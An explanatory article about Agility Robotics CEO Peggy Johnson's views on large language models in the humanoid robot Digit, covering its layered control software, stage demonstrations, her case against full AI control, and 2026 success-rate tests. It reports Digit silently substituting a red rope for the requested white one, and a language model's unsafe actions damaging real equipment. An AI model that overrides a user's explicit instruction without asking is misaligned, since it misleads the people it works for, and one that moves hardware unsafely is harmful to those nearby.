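# Peggy Johnson on foundation models and large language models in robots

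## Who is Peggy Johnson, and which parts of her company's robot use AI?

Peggy Johnson is the chief executive of Agility Robotics, an Oregon company that makes Digit, a two-legged robot for moving bins and parts in warehouses and factories. Since taking the job in March 2024, she has spoken publicly about what large AI models could do for robots. She expects them to let people instruct a robot in plain language and to shorten the time needed to teach it a new task, though she does not think AI should have full control of a heavy machine yet. How far to trust these opinions depends partly on her position and partly on Digit's systems, only some of which use AI.

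Johnson's background is in building technology businesses. She joined Qualcomm, the mobile-phone chip company, when it had about 100 employees and rose to executive vice president. She then ran business development at Microsoft, and later led the augmented-reality company Magic Leap while it turned towards business customers. Leak (2024) gives this outline in *QA8* before interviewing her at the annual meeting of Playground, a venture capital firm. Contrary Research, which profiles private companies, adds that she replaced Damion Shelton, one of Agility's founders, and was tasked with commercialisation and growth. Johnson told Leak that she had not known much about Agility beforehand, but was won over by seeing a robot do work that customers would pay for. Others at Agility have the robotics expertise, including co-founder Jonathan Hurst and the chief technology officer, Pras Velagapudi.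 Johnson speaks as a commercial executive, so the engineers' accounts of how Digit works are more authoritative than hers.

### Digit and its customers

Digit does repetitive lifting. Its legs are more birdlike than human and its hands resemble grippers or claws, according to ABC News' *Agility Robotics heads to Wall Street in a $2.5B bet* (2026). At a warehouse run by the logistics company GXO in Flowery Branch, Georgia, Digit takes plastic bins off mobile robots and sets them on conveyors. GXO says Digit has moved more than 100,000 bins there, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026). At a South Carolina plant of the parts maker Schaeffler, one Digit moves machine parts into an industrial washer. Agility's chief business officer, Daniel Diez, says in eWeek's *Digit v5 Humanoid Robot Targets 20-Hour Workdays With Rapid Charging* that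 the robot delivers parts faster than the washer can process them.

Digit is heavy enough that it could hurt somebody by falling over, though its published weight varies with the source and the version. Leak gave 140 pounds (about 64 kilograms) in 2024. MoveTheNeedle.news gives 129 kilograms, roughly twice as much, for Digit 5, which Agility unveiled in September 2026 and plans to sell from 2027.

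For that reason, the Digits now at work stay inside work cells, fenced or marked areas that people stay out of while the robot runs. Diez complained in *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), a Bloomberg story reprinted in Claims Journal, that nobody can put 150 robots into a warehouse if each needs its own plexiglass walls. Agility designed Digit 5 to work without the walls. Some promotional material wrongly describes Digits as already working among people. *Humanoid Robot ‘Digit’ Powered by Whole-Body Control Foundation Model*, a customer story from NVIDIA, the chipmaker that supplies and backs Agility, says the GXO robots work "alongside human crews".

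Claims Journal reports that by September 2026 Agility was operating in nine customer facilities and had logged more than 65,000 hours of robot operation. Both figures come from the company. A single robot would have to run non-stop for about seven and a half years to reach that many hours. In June, Robotics 24/7's *Agility Robotics goes public, merges with Churchill Capital Corp XI* described the facilities as "deployment commitments across nine customer facilities", which does not mean robots were already working at all nine. The Robot Report, a trade publication, described Digit at that time as "now in commercial trials". The hours figure was the same in June, September and November, so it is best read as a minimum.

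Agility's business is still small next to the $2.5 billion valuation it received in the merger that took it public. In 2025 it had about $1.8 million in revenue and an operating loss of $140 million, according to Claims Journal. It merged with a special-purpose acquisition company, a shell that lists its own shares first and then combines with a private business. Trading began on Nasdaq on 5 November 2026 (Deutscher, 2026, *Humanoid robot maker Agility Robotics debuts on the Nasdaq after SPAC merger*). The merger and related financing raised about $465 million before expenses, including $100 million of equity funding from before the closing (Turoczy, 2026, *First humanoid robot on the street*). In June the company had expected more than $620 million, according to The Robot Report.

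Agility also reports over $300 million in multi-year orders for Digit 5. Those orders depend on contractual milestones, features and specifications, so most of the income that would justify the share price has yet to be earned. Johnson's claims about what AI will do for Digit reach current and potential shareholders. That is a good reason to check her claims against the engineering, though it doesn't prove them wrong.

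### From an instruction to a shelf

Engineers used to write all of a robot's behaviour by hand. In this approach, called conventional control, they describe the robot and its surroundings in rules and equations and spell out each action. A simple movement could take skilled engineers weeks to program, according to *Agility and AI*, an undated Agility Robotics primer, and a change in the lighting or the floor could mean reprogramming the robot.

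In machine learning, an algorithm learns rules from data or practice. A large language model (LLM) is trained on huge amounts of text and can turn a spoken or written request into a plan. An LLM is one kind of foundation model, a large model that developers train once on broad data and then use for many tasks. A robotics foundation model is meant to guide robots. A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements.

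Agility has to produce its own data on robot movement because, according to the company's primer, there is no existing supply comparable to the public internet text that makers of language models could use. It collects some of the data by having people steer the robot and generates some in simulation.

Suppose a supervisor wants a bin moved from a conveyor to a shelf. Agility splits the job among three layers of software that run simultaneously at different speeds.

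Cognition, the slowest layer, has to identify the task, break it into steps (walk to the conveyor, pick up the bin, carry it over, set it down) and make sense of the surroundings. Agility says the useful tools here are LLMs and VLAs, both of which are trained on large amounts of existing data, but every Digit now at work may not use them. The company has shown language models directing Digit in staged tests. At Flowery Branch, a fleet-management program called Agility Arc coordinates the handover of bins between the mobile robots, Digit and the conveyors. Staff also use it to map the site and define the workflow.

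The skills layer turns a step such as "pick up the bin" into specific movements, including where the grippers go and how the grip should change if the bin is heavier than expected. Agility favours training this layer by demonstration, using recordings of a person steering the robot through a task. An engineer wearing a virtual-reality headset sees through Digit's cameras and uses two hand controllers to unload the bin, while the robot records its camera images, joint positions, force readings and hand locations. With enough varied repetitions, the engineers can train a model that handles the task in general rather than replaying one fixed script.

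This suits actions that people do easily but struggle to describe, such as adjusting their grip when the contents of a bin slide to one end. The drawback is the human labour, since an operator can record only a limited number of bins in a day. Agility says producing its own data is the most expensive way to get it.

Controls is the fastest layer, and it keeps Digit upright while the robot works. Picking up the bin shifts the robot's weight forward, reaching for the shelf shifts it again, and the floor may be slippery. Agility trains this layer by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a score. A virtual Digit tries a movement, receives a reward or a penalty, and gradually adjusts its behaviour to raise its score. This method suits balance because success is easy to define. Simulation makes the training practical, since a real Digit would have to crash thousands of times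 before it became reliable.

The layers overlap a little. Agility lists VLAs under cognition, but a VLA outputs movements, so it also belongs partly to skills. The division still helps in thinking about errors, because good balance doesn't correct a bad plan. A robot with excellent controls and a faulty planner will steadily carry the wrong bin to the wrong shelf.

### The whole-body control model

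Agility's fullest explanation of Digit's learned software covers a model in the controls layer. The company calls it a whole-body control foundation model and nicknames it the "motor cortex", after the brain region that governs voluntary movement. Humanoid.Guide's *Agility Whole-Body Control FM* dates the model's release to August 2025. Agility Robotics' *Training a Whole-Body Control Foundation Model* explains the engineering, beginning with why legs make whole-body control hard.

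Engineers worked out decades ago how to move a robot's hand to a chosen position when the arm is bolted to the floor. A standard calculation called inverse kinematics finds the joint angles that put the hand there. A walking robot is harder to plan for because it has no fixed base, and the physics of each leg changes whenever its foot lands or lifts off. Planning through those changes takes a great deal of computing, so engineers often assume that the feet stay put while the arms work. This assumption shortens the robot's reach and rules out the quick step that might keep it from falling after a shove.

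Agility wanted a controller that would accept the same simple request as the bolted-down arm and work out the footwork itself. The controller takes a steady stream of target positions and orientations for the arms and torso, and coordinates the arms, legs and torso to move towards them, including any steps needed for balance. To move the bin, the layers above would send a series of hand targets (in to the sides of the bin, up, across, onto the shelf) without specifying what the knees or ankles should do.

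Most research controllers for legged robots follow a commanded speed and direction, which makes training easier because the feedback is more forgiving. However, small errors add up, and a person or a planning program must keep correcting the drift. Digit's controller instead aims for a place, so the robot should return to its spot after a push. This requires a running estimate of the robot's location, which Agility concedes is not trivial to provide.

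The other choice was to express targets as points in space rather than joint angles. A script, a human operator or a language model can then direct Digit without knowing how its joints fit together. This matters for Johnson's hopes because a model that can locate an object can supply most of the information the controller needs.

The network is an LSTM (long short-term memory), a type of neural network that carries information forward from one moment to the next. It has fewer than one million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, while large language models commonly have billions. It does not process language or make plans. Agility calls it a foundation model because engineers build other abilities on top of it, which is a looser use of the term than usual.

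Agility did all the training in Isaac Sim, NVIDIA's physics simulator. The company picked target positions and orientations for Digit's hands at random, evenly across the robot's whole workspace, and linked them with movements of random speed. The score depended on how far each hand was from its target in position and angle. Many other groups start from motion-capture recordings of people. The resulting movements look lifelike, but human hands spend most of their time in a few regions, so a robot that learns from them gets little practice at the edges of its reach.

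The run covered decades of simulated time in three or four days. A decade is about 87,600 hours, so the virtual Digits practiced for far more hours than the real ones are reported to have worked for all customers combined. The engineers then put the finished network on the physical robot without training it further.

One of Johnson's selling points is Agility's data. In 2024 she told Leak that the company was gathering "a larger data lake than anyone else in the industry" from robots at work. That data may well help with planning and skills, but the selling point doesn't extend to the model that keeps Digit on its feet, which was trained on none of it.

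A controller can also learn behavior that works only in the simulator where it trained. Agility guards against this by running the same controller in a second simulator, MuJoCo, which models contact between objects differently. NVIDIA's customer story describes that check, along with training scenarios that vary the floor friction, the width of the aisles and the force of shoves. It also reports that the trained controller is in live use at GXO and Schaeffler, but gives no figure for how often Digit falls. The sources differ on the robot's work at Schaeffler, which NVIDIA describes as handling washing-machine housings and eWeek describes as putting machine parts into a washer.

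The Robot Report published a chart from Agility in which a reinforcement-learning controller handles disturbances much better than a hand-built one. In the same article, Agility admits that its first attempts showed "some weird behaviors". The improvement is plausible, and reinforcement learning is spreading through humanoid robotics, but the estimate of its size comes from Agility's own comparison.

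### What Johnson said about AI in 2024

"We didn't rely on AI to deploy Digit originally," Johnson told Leak, then said that the company had used reinforcement learning since about 2020. Reinforcement learning is a form of AI, so these statements conflict if taken literally, but she probably had two kinds of intelligence in mind. Reinforcement learning had helped to optimise the movement of the legs and arms, which she called physical intelligence. What she called semantic intelligence, which deals with tasks and their meaning, became an opportunity for Agility only around the time ChatGPT appeared.

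On that reading, both Agility's primer and the dates support her account. The primer credits traditional control methods with the company's first reliable and safe system. GXO, Digit's first paying customer, began its pilot in late 2023 and signed a multi-year agreement in June 2024, more than a year before the release of the whole-body control model. Digit also won that customer without a language model directing it.

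Agility was still using hand-written control in November 2026, when MoveTheNeedle.news described its way of developing skills as a combination of conventional control, remote-operated demonstrations, simulation and reinforcement learning. In its primer, the company says it hopes "eventually" to have a single powerful model that can learn new tasks with very little extra training.

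## What have Digit's language-model demonstrations shown?

Johnson wants people to be able to tell Digit what to do in their own words. She calls the missing ability "semantic intelligence", which covers working out what a request refers to and what steps it requires. In Agility Robotics' *Humanoid Robots Entering the Workforce*, a 2024 podcast interview with the journalist Bob Safian, she said foundation models would also help Digit learn new skills much faster than when an engineer has to program them. The commercial attraction is flexibility. Engineers normally write each workflow, the ordered set of steps that makes up a job, but Johnson told TechInformed in November 2024 that with AI a robot could do "one job in the morning and another in the afternoon".

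Agility has been showing early demonstrations of Digit using language models since 2023, mostly on stage or in short videos. They are decent evidence that a language model can turn an ordinary sentence into a series of movements Digit already knows. They are much weaker evidence about reliability, because the published accounts include no success rates and no timed comparison with an engineer programming the same job.

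### The lightsaber test

In 2023, before Johnson joined, Agility set up a test area with three different boxes and numbered towers of several heights. Digit was told to take the box "the color of Darth Vader's lightsaber" to the tallest tower in the front row. It did so, slowly, according to the news-briefing site OODA Loop. Pras Velagapudi, now Agility's chief technology officer, said the team had given Digit information about the area but nothing specific about its tasks.

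The video showed the language model's running text on screen, including the line "I should find out what commands I can use." Engineers give such a model a list of commands that the robot's other software can already carry out. For a job like this one, the list might include walking to a location, picking up a box and putting it down. To plan, the model only has to choose commands from the list and put them in a sensible order.

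Digit's model also checked which items and locations were available. It inferred that the request referred to the red box, "box2", because the lightsaber is red, and that the tallest tower in the front row was "tower4". Its first step was to go to box2, and the remaining steps would be to pick up the box, carry it to tower4 and set it down. Other software handled the grip and footsteps, in line with Agility's three-layer design.

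The language model contributed general knowledge. Nobody at Agility had to write a rule about the colour of a film villain's sword, because the model had learned the colour from its training text. It also combined two conditions, height and row, that an engineer would have had to anticipate in a conventional program.

The test was also easier because Digit probably didn't have to find unfamiliar objects with its cameras. Labels such as "box2" and "tower4" suggest that the model was working from a prepared description of the area. Velagapudi said the team had tried commands of varying complexity, but the published result is one success, with no count of the failures. Agility Robotics' own short description, *Embodied Artificial Intelligence*, calls the demonstration "a glimpse at the future", which seems about right.

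### An oven, some trash and three shirts

The next demonstration came in March 2024, the month Johnson took over. For a keynote by NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, Digit responded to a voice command by pulling a "freshly baked batch of GPUs" out of an oven, according to Agility Robotics' *Controlling Humanoid Robots with LLMs and Voice Commands*. NVIDIA sells GPUs, the chips used to train AI models, so the scene was partly a joke. In a later post, Agility Robotics (2025) counted it among its earliest demonstrations of language models controlling Digit.

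Agility's description leaves out the wording of the command, what information the model had about the oven and how many attempts the team made. A single rehearsed request is also a poor test of planning, since an ordinary voice menu could trigger the same routine.

Johnson described a more ambitious test to Safian. Somebody told Digit to "go pick up all this trash", and it looked around, picked up the trash and put it in the right bins. The command named no object, so the system had to decide what counted as trash. It also had to match each piece to a bin and recognise when it had finished. The only evidence is Johnson's one-sentence account. She didn't say how many items there were, what Digit already knew about the bins or whether it made mistakes.

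Digit moved on to laundry that autumn. It sorted some on stage with Johnson at the Wall Street Journal's technology conference, according to OODA Loop's *A Robot That Can Fold Laundry*, and did more at Web Summit in Portugal in November. The Web Summit demonstration is the most informative of 2024 because TechInformed's reporter described what went wrong.

Digit easily put a grey shirt into a basket. Johnson then wanted a green shirt placed on top of a grey one. After about ten seconds of processing, Digit put a pink shirt in the basket instead. The green shirt also had stripes, and the robot did better when the request mentioned a striped shirt. For the last task, Digit was supposed to scoop up all three shirts, but it took them one at a time, dropped one and needed roughly another ten seconds before it could pick it up again.

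TechInformed attributes the failures to tasks the team hadn't rehearsed, which are the tasks language control is supposed to make possible. The failures probably had different causes. With the green shirt, the system failed to connect the words to the right object. The scooping problem may have come from the command list. If Digit had a command for picking up one item but none for gathering a pile, the best available plan was to repeat that command three times. In that case, a better language model wouldn't fix the problem, because Digit would still lack the movement.

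### The red rope in Barcelona

Johnson's best-known demonstration took place in March 2025 at Mobile World Congress, a telecoms trade show in Barcelona. She used an iPad and voice commands to tell Digit to put coloured items into a bin, and Google's Gemini 2.0 model interpreted the instructions. According to ITPro's *Can robots work safely alongside humans?* (2025), Digit moved one item, a yellow sponge, slowly and meticulously. The article points out that when such a task needed detailed programming, it was easier to pick up the sponge yourself.

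Johnson was interested mainly in the preparation, not speed. She called it "a laborious job for an engineer" and said she could now build a workflow by voice. Used this way, a language model could help set up a job that Digit then repeats all day, without interpreting a new sentence for every bin.

Mobile World Live (2025) reports that Johnson then mistakenly asked for a white rope coil when there wasn't one, and Digit put a red coil in the bin instead. "That outsmarted me," she said.

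She treats the substitution as helpful inference, and she may be right. She presumably wanted some rope in the bin, the only coil available was red, and a human helper might well have chosen it too. Conventional software that searched for a white coil would have stopped with an error. If language models can handle small mistakes like this, people won't need to learn a robot's exact vocabulary.

But Digit also changed an instruction, apparently without asking. Although colour didn't matter much on that stage, in a warehouse it could be the only way to tell one customer's order from another's. If a supervisor asks for the white bin and only a red one has arrived, the robot should usually report that the white bin is missing.

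Digit may not have made a clever inference. A planner that has to choose from a list of visible objects might pick the nearest match because it has no command for replying that the item isn't there. The pink shirt incident makes this possibility worth taking seriously, because Digit took the wrong shirt even though the correct one was available. The 2023 video displayed the model's reasoning, which would help distinguish a deliberate substitution from a bad match, but reports of the Barcelona demonstration include nothing similar.

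For industrial work, the worry about changed instructions should matter more than the compliment. Both tests needed inference, but in the lightsaber test the system identified the box the speaker meant, while in Barcelona it overrode a word the speaker had used. Engineers could give the model a command for asking a question and require the model to use it whenever no object fits the description. They could then request missing objects a few hundred times and count how often Digit asks, stops or substitutes something. The single error with the coil of rope can't show how often each happens. It is also poor evidence about what a current model would do, because Google has since released much stronger models than Gemini 2.0.

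That same month, Digit shopped for groceries at NVIDIA's GTC conference, in a scene much like the Barcelona one. According to The Robot Report's *Agility Robotics explains how to train a whole-body control foundation model* (2025), a state machine, rather than a language model, managed that task. A state machine is a set of stages with fixed rules for moving from one to the next, such as "if the item is in the gripper, go to the basket". A separate vision model, able to look for objects described in words, found the groceries. Software then converted their positions in the camera image into points in space for Digit's movement controller. In a separate test, Agility tried directing the same controller with a research version of Gemini.

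### Why Agility can swap models

Agility builds Digit to be model-agnostic, so one company's language model can replace another's. Johnson said in an interview with Mobile World Live that the company chose this approach because robotics foundation models are "still in their infancy". The article lists Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT as compatible. In Barcelona, she said that the models all work slightly differently and that Agility wanted to use "whichever one is working best" for a given job.

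Being able to switch models is sensible while they are changing quickly. A company that built its robot around one supplier's model could be stuck with an outdated planner or higher prices. Switching is also fairly practical because Digit's movement controller is separate from the planner, so Agility doesn't have to retrain the robot's balance each time.

Digit may behave differently depending on which compatible model it uses. Johnson told TechInformed that when asked to demonstrate love, Digit might show heart-shaped eyes with a model from Anthropic, while another model might have it arrange boxes in the shape of a heart. These models are probably ready-made planners that Agility connects to the robot, although the article describes Digit as "trained" on them.

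Both responses to the love request are charming, but the same variation between models would matter more with an ambiguous work order. Digit might ask about a missing white coil when running one model and hand over the red one when running another. Agility would therefore need to repeat its tests whenever it switched models, and perhaps whenever a supplier updated a model it already uses. Being model-agnostic makes it easier for Agility to buy a better planner, but the company still has to determine which planner is better.

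### Does Agility's data give it an advantage?

If Agility can swap language models, its competitors can probably buy the same ones. Johnson has argued that Agility's advantage is its operating data. She told Leak in 2024 that the company had three years of it and "a three year head start on everybody". She also said that foundation-model developers were talking to Agility about using the data. Most of it must have come from trials, since Digit's first paying customer began its pilot only in late 2023.

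By June 2026 the company was presenting this as a "data flywheel", according to *Humanoid maker Agility Robotics to go public through SPAC merger* (Demaitre, 2026). The idea is that working robots produce data, the data improves the robots, and better robots win more work. A company announcement carried by I-Connect007 calls the result "a compounding advantage".

Working in real warehouses plausibly gives Digit some advantage in training data, because it encounters more scuffed bins, bad lighting and awkwardly parked carts than a competitor that works only in a laboratory. But many hours of data can contain very little variety. At the Wall Street Journal conference, Johnson said that Digit did its job at GXO "over and over and over again". A model probably learns much less from the ten-thousandth bin than from the first hundred, unless something unusual happens.

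The language demonstrations also don't test the claim. Gemini's ability to interpret a sentence came from Google's training, and Digit could have attempted the rope task without any customer data. A proper test would compare two versions of a skill, one trained with the customer data and one without, on a job that neither was trained on. Agility's public accounts of its AI don't include such a comparison, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

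The claim about faster learning has a similar gap. In McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*, Johnson says that with AI, "we can teach the robot skills quicker than engineers programming them can." That could mean putting familiar actions in a new order, as the language model did in the lightsaber test, or acquiring a new physical ability, such as scooping up a pile of shirts. The stage demonstrations support the first meaning, but Agility still relies largely on recorded demonstrations and simulation to teach new physical abilities.

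Johnson's emphasis had shifted by 2026, though she doesn't appear to have changed her mind. In Barcelona she had said that a machine acting on a spoken command was "going to change everything". At the June 2026 investor briefing she said, "Companies don't buy tech; they buy solutions," and complained that headlines about AI overlook the physical problems companies still have to solve. She was still optimistic about the pace of development. In Webull's *Agility Opens New Fremont Facility to Accelerate Physical AI Development*, a company announcement, she says that being in Silicon Valley will help Agility develop new capabilities for Digit faster. Her change in tone may be mostly due to her audience, since investors care about orders and working robots.

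### Language models in customers' daily work

There is no good public evidence that any customer site uses a language model to plan Digit's daily work. At GXO's Flowery Branch warehouse, the site with the best-documented routine, staff set the workflow in Agility Arc. Digit repeats the same short route there all day, so it has little need to interpret new instructions.

In The Star's *How Agility Robotics uses artificial intelligence* (December 2025), Velagapudi lists control, learning skills, balance and recognising objects as uses of AI in Digit. He doesn't mention planning from language. He does say that Agility's staff use AI tools for documentation, program management and help with coding, so language models may contribute to Digit indirectly even where none is directing the robot.

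Neither Mobile World Live nor TechInformed identifies a customer using language models with Digit in production, though their descriptions give that impression. Mobile World Live says that Agility "integrated" language models so that Digit could learn tasks quickly and respond to speech. TechInformed says that most commands go through an iPad because factories are noisy, but a worker can press a button on an iPad without using a language model.

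Agility's hardware plans suggest that it wants to move in this direction. In August 2025, Agility Robotics (2025) wrote that NVIDIA's Jetson Thor, a computer small enough to fit in a robot, would let Digit run larger reasoning models on board at customer sites, which it described as an area for exploration. Its undated AI primer says Agility is still "building towards" a future in which working robots receive new skills through cloud updates. The public record so far consists of demonstrations, though a customer could be testing language planning privately.

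## Why does Johnson say AI should not fully control a robot yet?

Johnson thinks AI models still make too many unpredictable mistakes to have full control of a robot as heavy as Digit. She objects only to full control, and she expects that limit to be temporary.

### What she has said

Johnson explained her view most fully in her 2024 podcast interview with Bob Safian. He asked whether adding AI to Digit was like a software upgrade, or whether the AI taught itself in ways that people don't fully understand. Johnson said it was the latter, which was why "you don't want to use AI fully to control the robot right now", according to the Masters of Scale transcript. She said AI was "not always perfect", and a robot that weighed about 160 pounds and had enough torque to lift heavy things needed "a known platform". She said Agility wouldn't "make that swap" to AI control until AI was much further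 along.

Johnson objects that AI makes mistakes and that people can't see why. Engineers can often design around a part that fails once in a thousand uses if they know what makes it fail. A model that fails just as rarely, but for reasons no one can find, is harder to guard against.

She repeated the point at the sponge-and-rope demonstration in Barcelona in March 2025. She acknowledged that even such a simple display could go wrong and said, "It's why you don't want AI to completely control a robot right now." ITPro also quotes her as saying that Agility overlays AI on a "traditionally controlled robot".

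The McKinsey interview probably dates from 2025, because Johnson says in it that Agility will introduce its next robot "at the end of next year", and the company unveiled Digit 5 in September 2026. The interview could also date from late 2024, because the schedule seems to have slipped. In July 2024, at the conference recorded in Fortune's *Brainstorm Tech 2024*, she expected Digit to be able to work near people within about 18 months.

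Johnson told McKinsey that AI can hallucinate, or produce confident but false outputs, and that Agility can't let a big, heavy robot "act upon a wrong answer". The company's robots are "not 100 percent reliant on AI", but she thinks some probably will be "sometime in the future". She was still cautious in July 2026, when she told Nikkei Asia that working safely around people was the industry's biggest challenge, according to OODA Loop's *Safety still the main hurdle for humanoid robot industry, says Agility CEO*.

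### The argument and the comparison with chatbots

Johnson argues that AI shouldn't have full control of a robot until AI models become much more reliable, because they sometimes give wrong outputs and nobody can reliably predict which ones. Digit is heavy and strong enough to injure someone if it acts on a wrong output, and Agility has another way to control the robot that its engineers understand better.

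Johnson says little about conventional control, but her conclusion depends on it being safer than AI. If conventionally controlled robots injured people just as often, AI's imperfections would be no reason to avoid AI.

Hallucinations are usually easier to catch in a chatbot than in a robot. If a chatbot invents a court case, a lawyer can look it up before citing it. But if a robot moves its arm the wrong way, the arm has already moved by the time anyone sees the mistake. People also don't have time to approve each movement in advance. For example, Boston Dynamics trained a model to choose actions for its humanoid robot Atlas, and the model generally carries out 0.8 seconds of movement before it calculates the next batch.

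The contrast isn't absolute, because software that can delete files or send payments may also do damage before anyone objects, and a robot can show its plan in words and wait for approval. A supervisor could easily check "go to box2", but not the hundreds of small adjustments involved in gripping the box. This is a decent reason to trust AI with plans before movements.

Supervisors can also misjudge a robot's decisions as they happen, which makes it hard to stop the bad ones. Johnson told Fortune that during the trash test, Digit put bubble wrap in with the landfill waste, and the people watching groaned because they thought it was a mistake. But bubble wrap wasn't recyclable, so Digit was right.

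### How a small error rate becomes an injury

The harm from AI errors depends partly on where the robot is and what it is doing. A simple way to estimate it is:

harmful events = actions × error rate × chance a person is in reach × chance the error injures them

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose Digit performs a million actions and gets 1 in 1,000 wrong, which makes 1,000 errors. If a person is within reach for 1 in 100 of those errors, 10 happen near somebody. If 1 in 10 of those causes an injury, there is on average one injury per million actions.

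Each precaution lowers a different number:

- A more accurate model lowers the error rate.
- A fence lowers the chance that a person is in reach.
- Slower movements and lighter loads lower the chance that an error injures someone.
- Johnson's limit lowers the number of actions that the AI controls, although the software that takes over those actions has an error rate of its own.

Suppose a fence cuts the chance of a person being in reach from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. Expected injuries fall from 0.1 to 0.001, the same improvement as making the AI a hundred times more accurate. Agility can therefore tolerate a fair number of software errors inside a fenced work cell, but the same errors would be far more dangerous without the fence.

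The probabilities in the formula can also affect one another. A person who walks into view changes the robot's camera images, which might make an error more likely when an error is most dangerous. An error rate measured in an empty test area would then be too low for areas with people.

Errors also add up over a job. If a job has ten steps and each succeeds 99% of the time, all ten succeed only about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰). This assumes that failures are independent and the robot can't recover from them. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) calculate in *What “Safe Robot” Means* that a robot making 10,000 movements a day at the same 99% success rate would make 100 mistakes a day. Most mistakes in a warehouse would be dropped or misplaced bins, but a person who walks over to fix one is within the robot's reach.

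### How much of the "known platform" is AI?

Johnson's distinction between AI and a "known platform" is not entirely clear. The whole-body control model that keeps Digit balanced is itself learned, so Digit has no known platform if the term means software without AI.

It is more defensible to distinguish narrow learned control, which engineers can test heavily, from open-ended decisions. Digit's balance controller has one well-defined job, so engineers can count its falls and repeat the test many times in simulation. A language model may have to handle any sentence in any setting, and nobody can list every correct response in advance. This is a difference of degree, since a balance controller can also encounter a floor or a shove unlike anything in its training.

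Johnson's emphasis on weight also applies to the balance controller, since a fall could hurt someone. If a language model chooses the wrong shirt, the result is usually just a picking error. The model could cause an injury only by sending Digit somewhere dangerous or starting a forceful movement near a person, perhaps because it had misclassified an aisle as empty.

A better rule would limit each part of the software according to how much harm its mistakes could do and how well engineers have tested it. That rule would still keep today's language models from directly controlling Digit's arms, which is probably what Johnson has in mind. It would also require strong evidence that the balance controller is safe, even though Agility knows it well.

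### The case for giving learned models more control

Some robot makers think extensive learned control is the way to make humanoids useful. In an end-to-end system, a learned model turns camera images and an instruction into movement, without engineers programming the stages in between. Boston Dynamics says "building AI generalist robots is the most viable path" to humanoids with the wide range of abilities needed for useful work.

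The company and the Toyota Research Institute trained a policy with 450 million parameters on recordings of people steering robots through many tasks. The policy takes in camera images, data on the robot's own position and a written prompt, and sends commands to Atlas 30 times a second. In one uncut video, Atlas folds the legs of a robot dog and puts them on a shelf, pulls out a low bin to store other parts, then empties a second bin into a cart. A person or program still has to supply a new prompt for each of the three stages.

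Boston Dynamics argues that this approach can handle jobs that are extremely hard to program by hand, such as tying a rope or spreading a tablecloth, because soft objects keep changing shape. It also says that early versions of the policy couldn't cope when a part fell on the floor or a bin lid closed. The team recorded examples of the robot recovering and added them to the training data, and the new policy could respond without any change to the algorithm.

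The recovery argument is a serious objection to Johnson's position. Engineers who write explicit rules have to foresee each accident, and a robot isn't safe just because people can read its rules. If learned policies eventually handle surprises better than explicit rules do, barring them from controlling robots could cause injuries.

There is not yet enough evidence to support giving AI full control of a robot. Boston Dynamics says that policies trained on many tasks "generalize and recover better" than policies trained on a few, but its account gives no success rates and doesn't compare these learned policies with conventional software.

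Atlas also still has engineered control beneath its AI policy. The policy sends commands through the same interface that the human operators use, and that system is built on model predictive control, which uses equations to predict how the robot's body will move over the next moments. This is fairly close to Johnson's idea of AI laid over a traditionally controlled robot, although the AI in Atlas decides much more than a planner that picks commands from a list.

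Figure AI, a competing humanoid maker, joins planning and movement more closely in its Helix system. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2026) reports that a slow vision-language model passes a string of numbers representing meaning to a fast policy that runs 200 times a second. The numbers can carry details that no fixed command list includes. If Digit failed to scoop up three shirts because it had no command for scooping, a design like Helix might avoid the problem. However, a supervisor can't read and approve the numbers as they could a written plan.

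### How often do current models succeed?

Tests from 2026 strongly support Johnson's claim that AI isn't reliable enough yet. Most use simulation, which can be a good guide to real performance. In *MolmoSpaces*, Kim, Pumacay and colleagues (2026) built a large set of simulated indoor scenes and compared models' simulated scores on picking up objects with the results of 752 attempts by real robots. The correlation was 0.96, so models that did better in simulation also tended to do better in reality.

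*MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (Guru, Argus and colleagues, 2026) uses those scenes for harder tasks, such as finding an object in clutter or picking up a hot pan by the handle. Zhang and colleagues let OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose language model, choose every movement target in the 42 simulated tasks from *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Those tasks test precision, memory, long sequences, unfamiliar surroundings and open-ended instructions. *LM-X* (2026) provides results from real robots, after each model had extra training on the tasks.

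| Source | Setting | Tasks and trials | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guru and colleagues | Simulation, five robot foundation models | 8 tasks, 500 to 1,000 scenes each | 26.6% for the best model on its best task |
| Zhang and colleagues | Simulation, GPT-6 Astra | 42 tasks, 50 trials each | 22.48% (best of 40 specialised robot policies: 19.34%) |
| *LM-X* | Real robots, three models trained on the tasks | 7 tasks, 20 trials each per model | 73.5%, 50.7% and 36.4% |

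None of these results is close to the 99% in the earlier example, but they are success rates for whole tasks, not single steps. They also don't measure Digit's reliability at its normal work, because the simulated tests used robot arms on varied and often unfamiliar jobs, whereas Digit moves known bins along a fixed route. Failures are also usually harmless, such as a missed grasp.

The kinds of failure in the tests by Guru and colleagues are still relevant to Johnson's argument. Success fell by more than half when five or more other objects surrounded the target, mainly because the models went for the wrong object, much as Digit did with the pink shirt. In 500 scenes, none of the five models retrieved an object from a closed container such as a drawer. A planning program with extra information about the scenes completed every one, so they were all solvable.

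Small changes can also have large effects. Kim and colleagues found that covering the camera on the robot's wrist cut the success rate of one widely used model, π0.5, to 2%. An older model did almost as well as π0.5 when the instructions used wording common in its training data, but fell 14 points behind with other wording. In a warehouse, a dirty lens or an unusual phrase could also make a robot fail more often.

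GPT-6 Astra interpreted many tasks correctly but couldn't physically carry them out. It succeeded in 31% of trials with open-ended instructions but only 4% of those requiring precision. In one simulated trial, it knocked over a tower while reaching for the next block. When Zhang and colleagues tried language-model control on real hardware, unsafe actions damaged equipment. These results are good evidence for Johnson's caution, because a model can interpret an instruction correctly and still move a robot dangerously.

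Guru and colleagues also tested a modular system, in which an AI model interprets the scene and separate software plans the movement. It succeeded nearly twice as often as the best robot foundation model at picking objects out of clutter, though clutter hurt its performance too. This somewhat supports Agility's layered design, for now. They also found that AI models struggled to judge from video whether an attempt had succeeded, so adding a second AI to check the robot's work may not help much.

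### How long might "right now" last?

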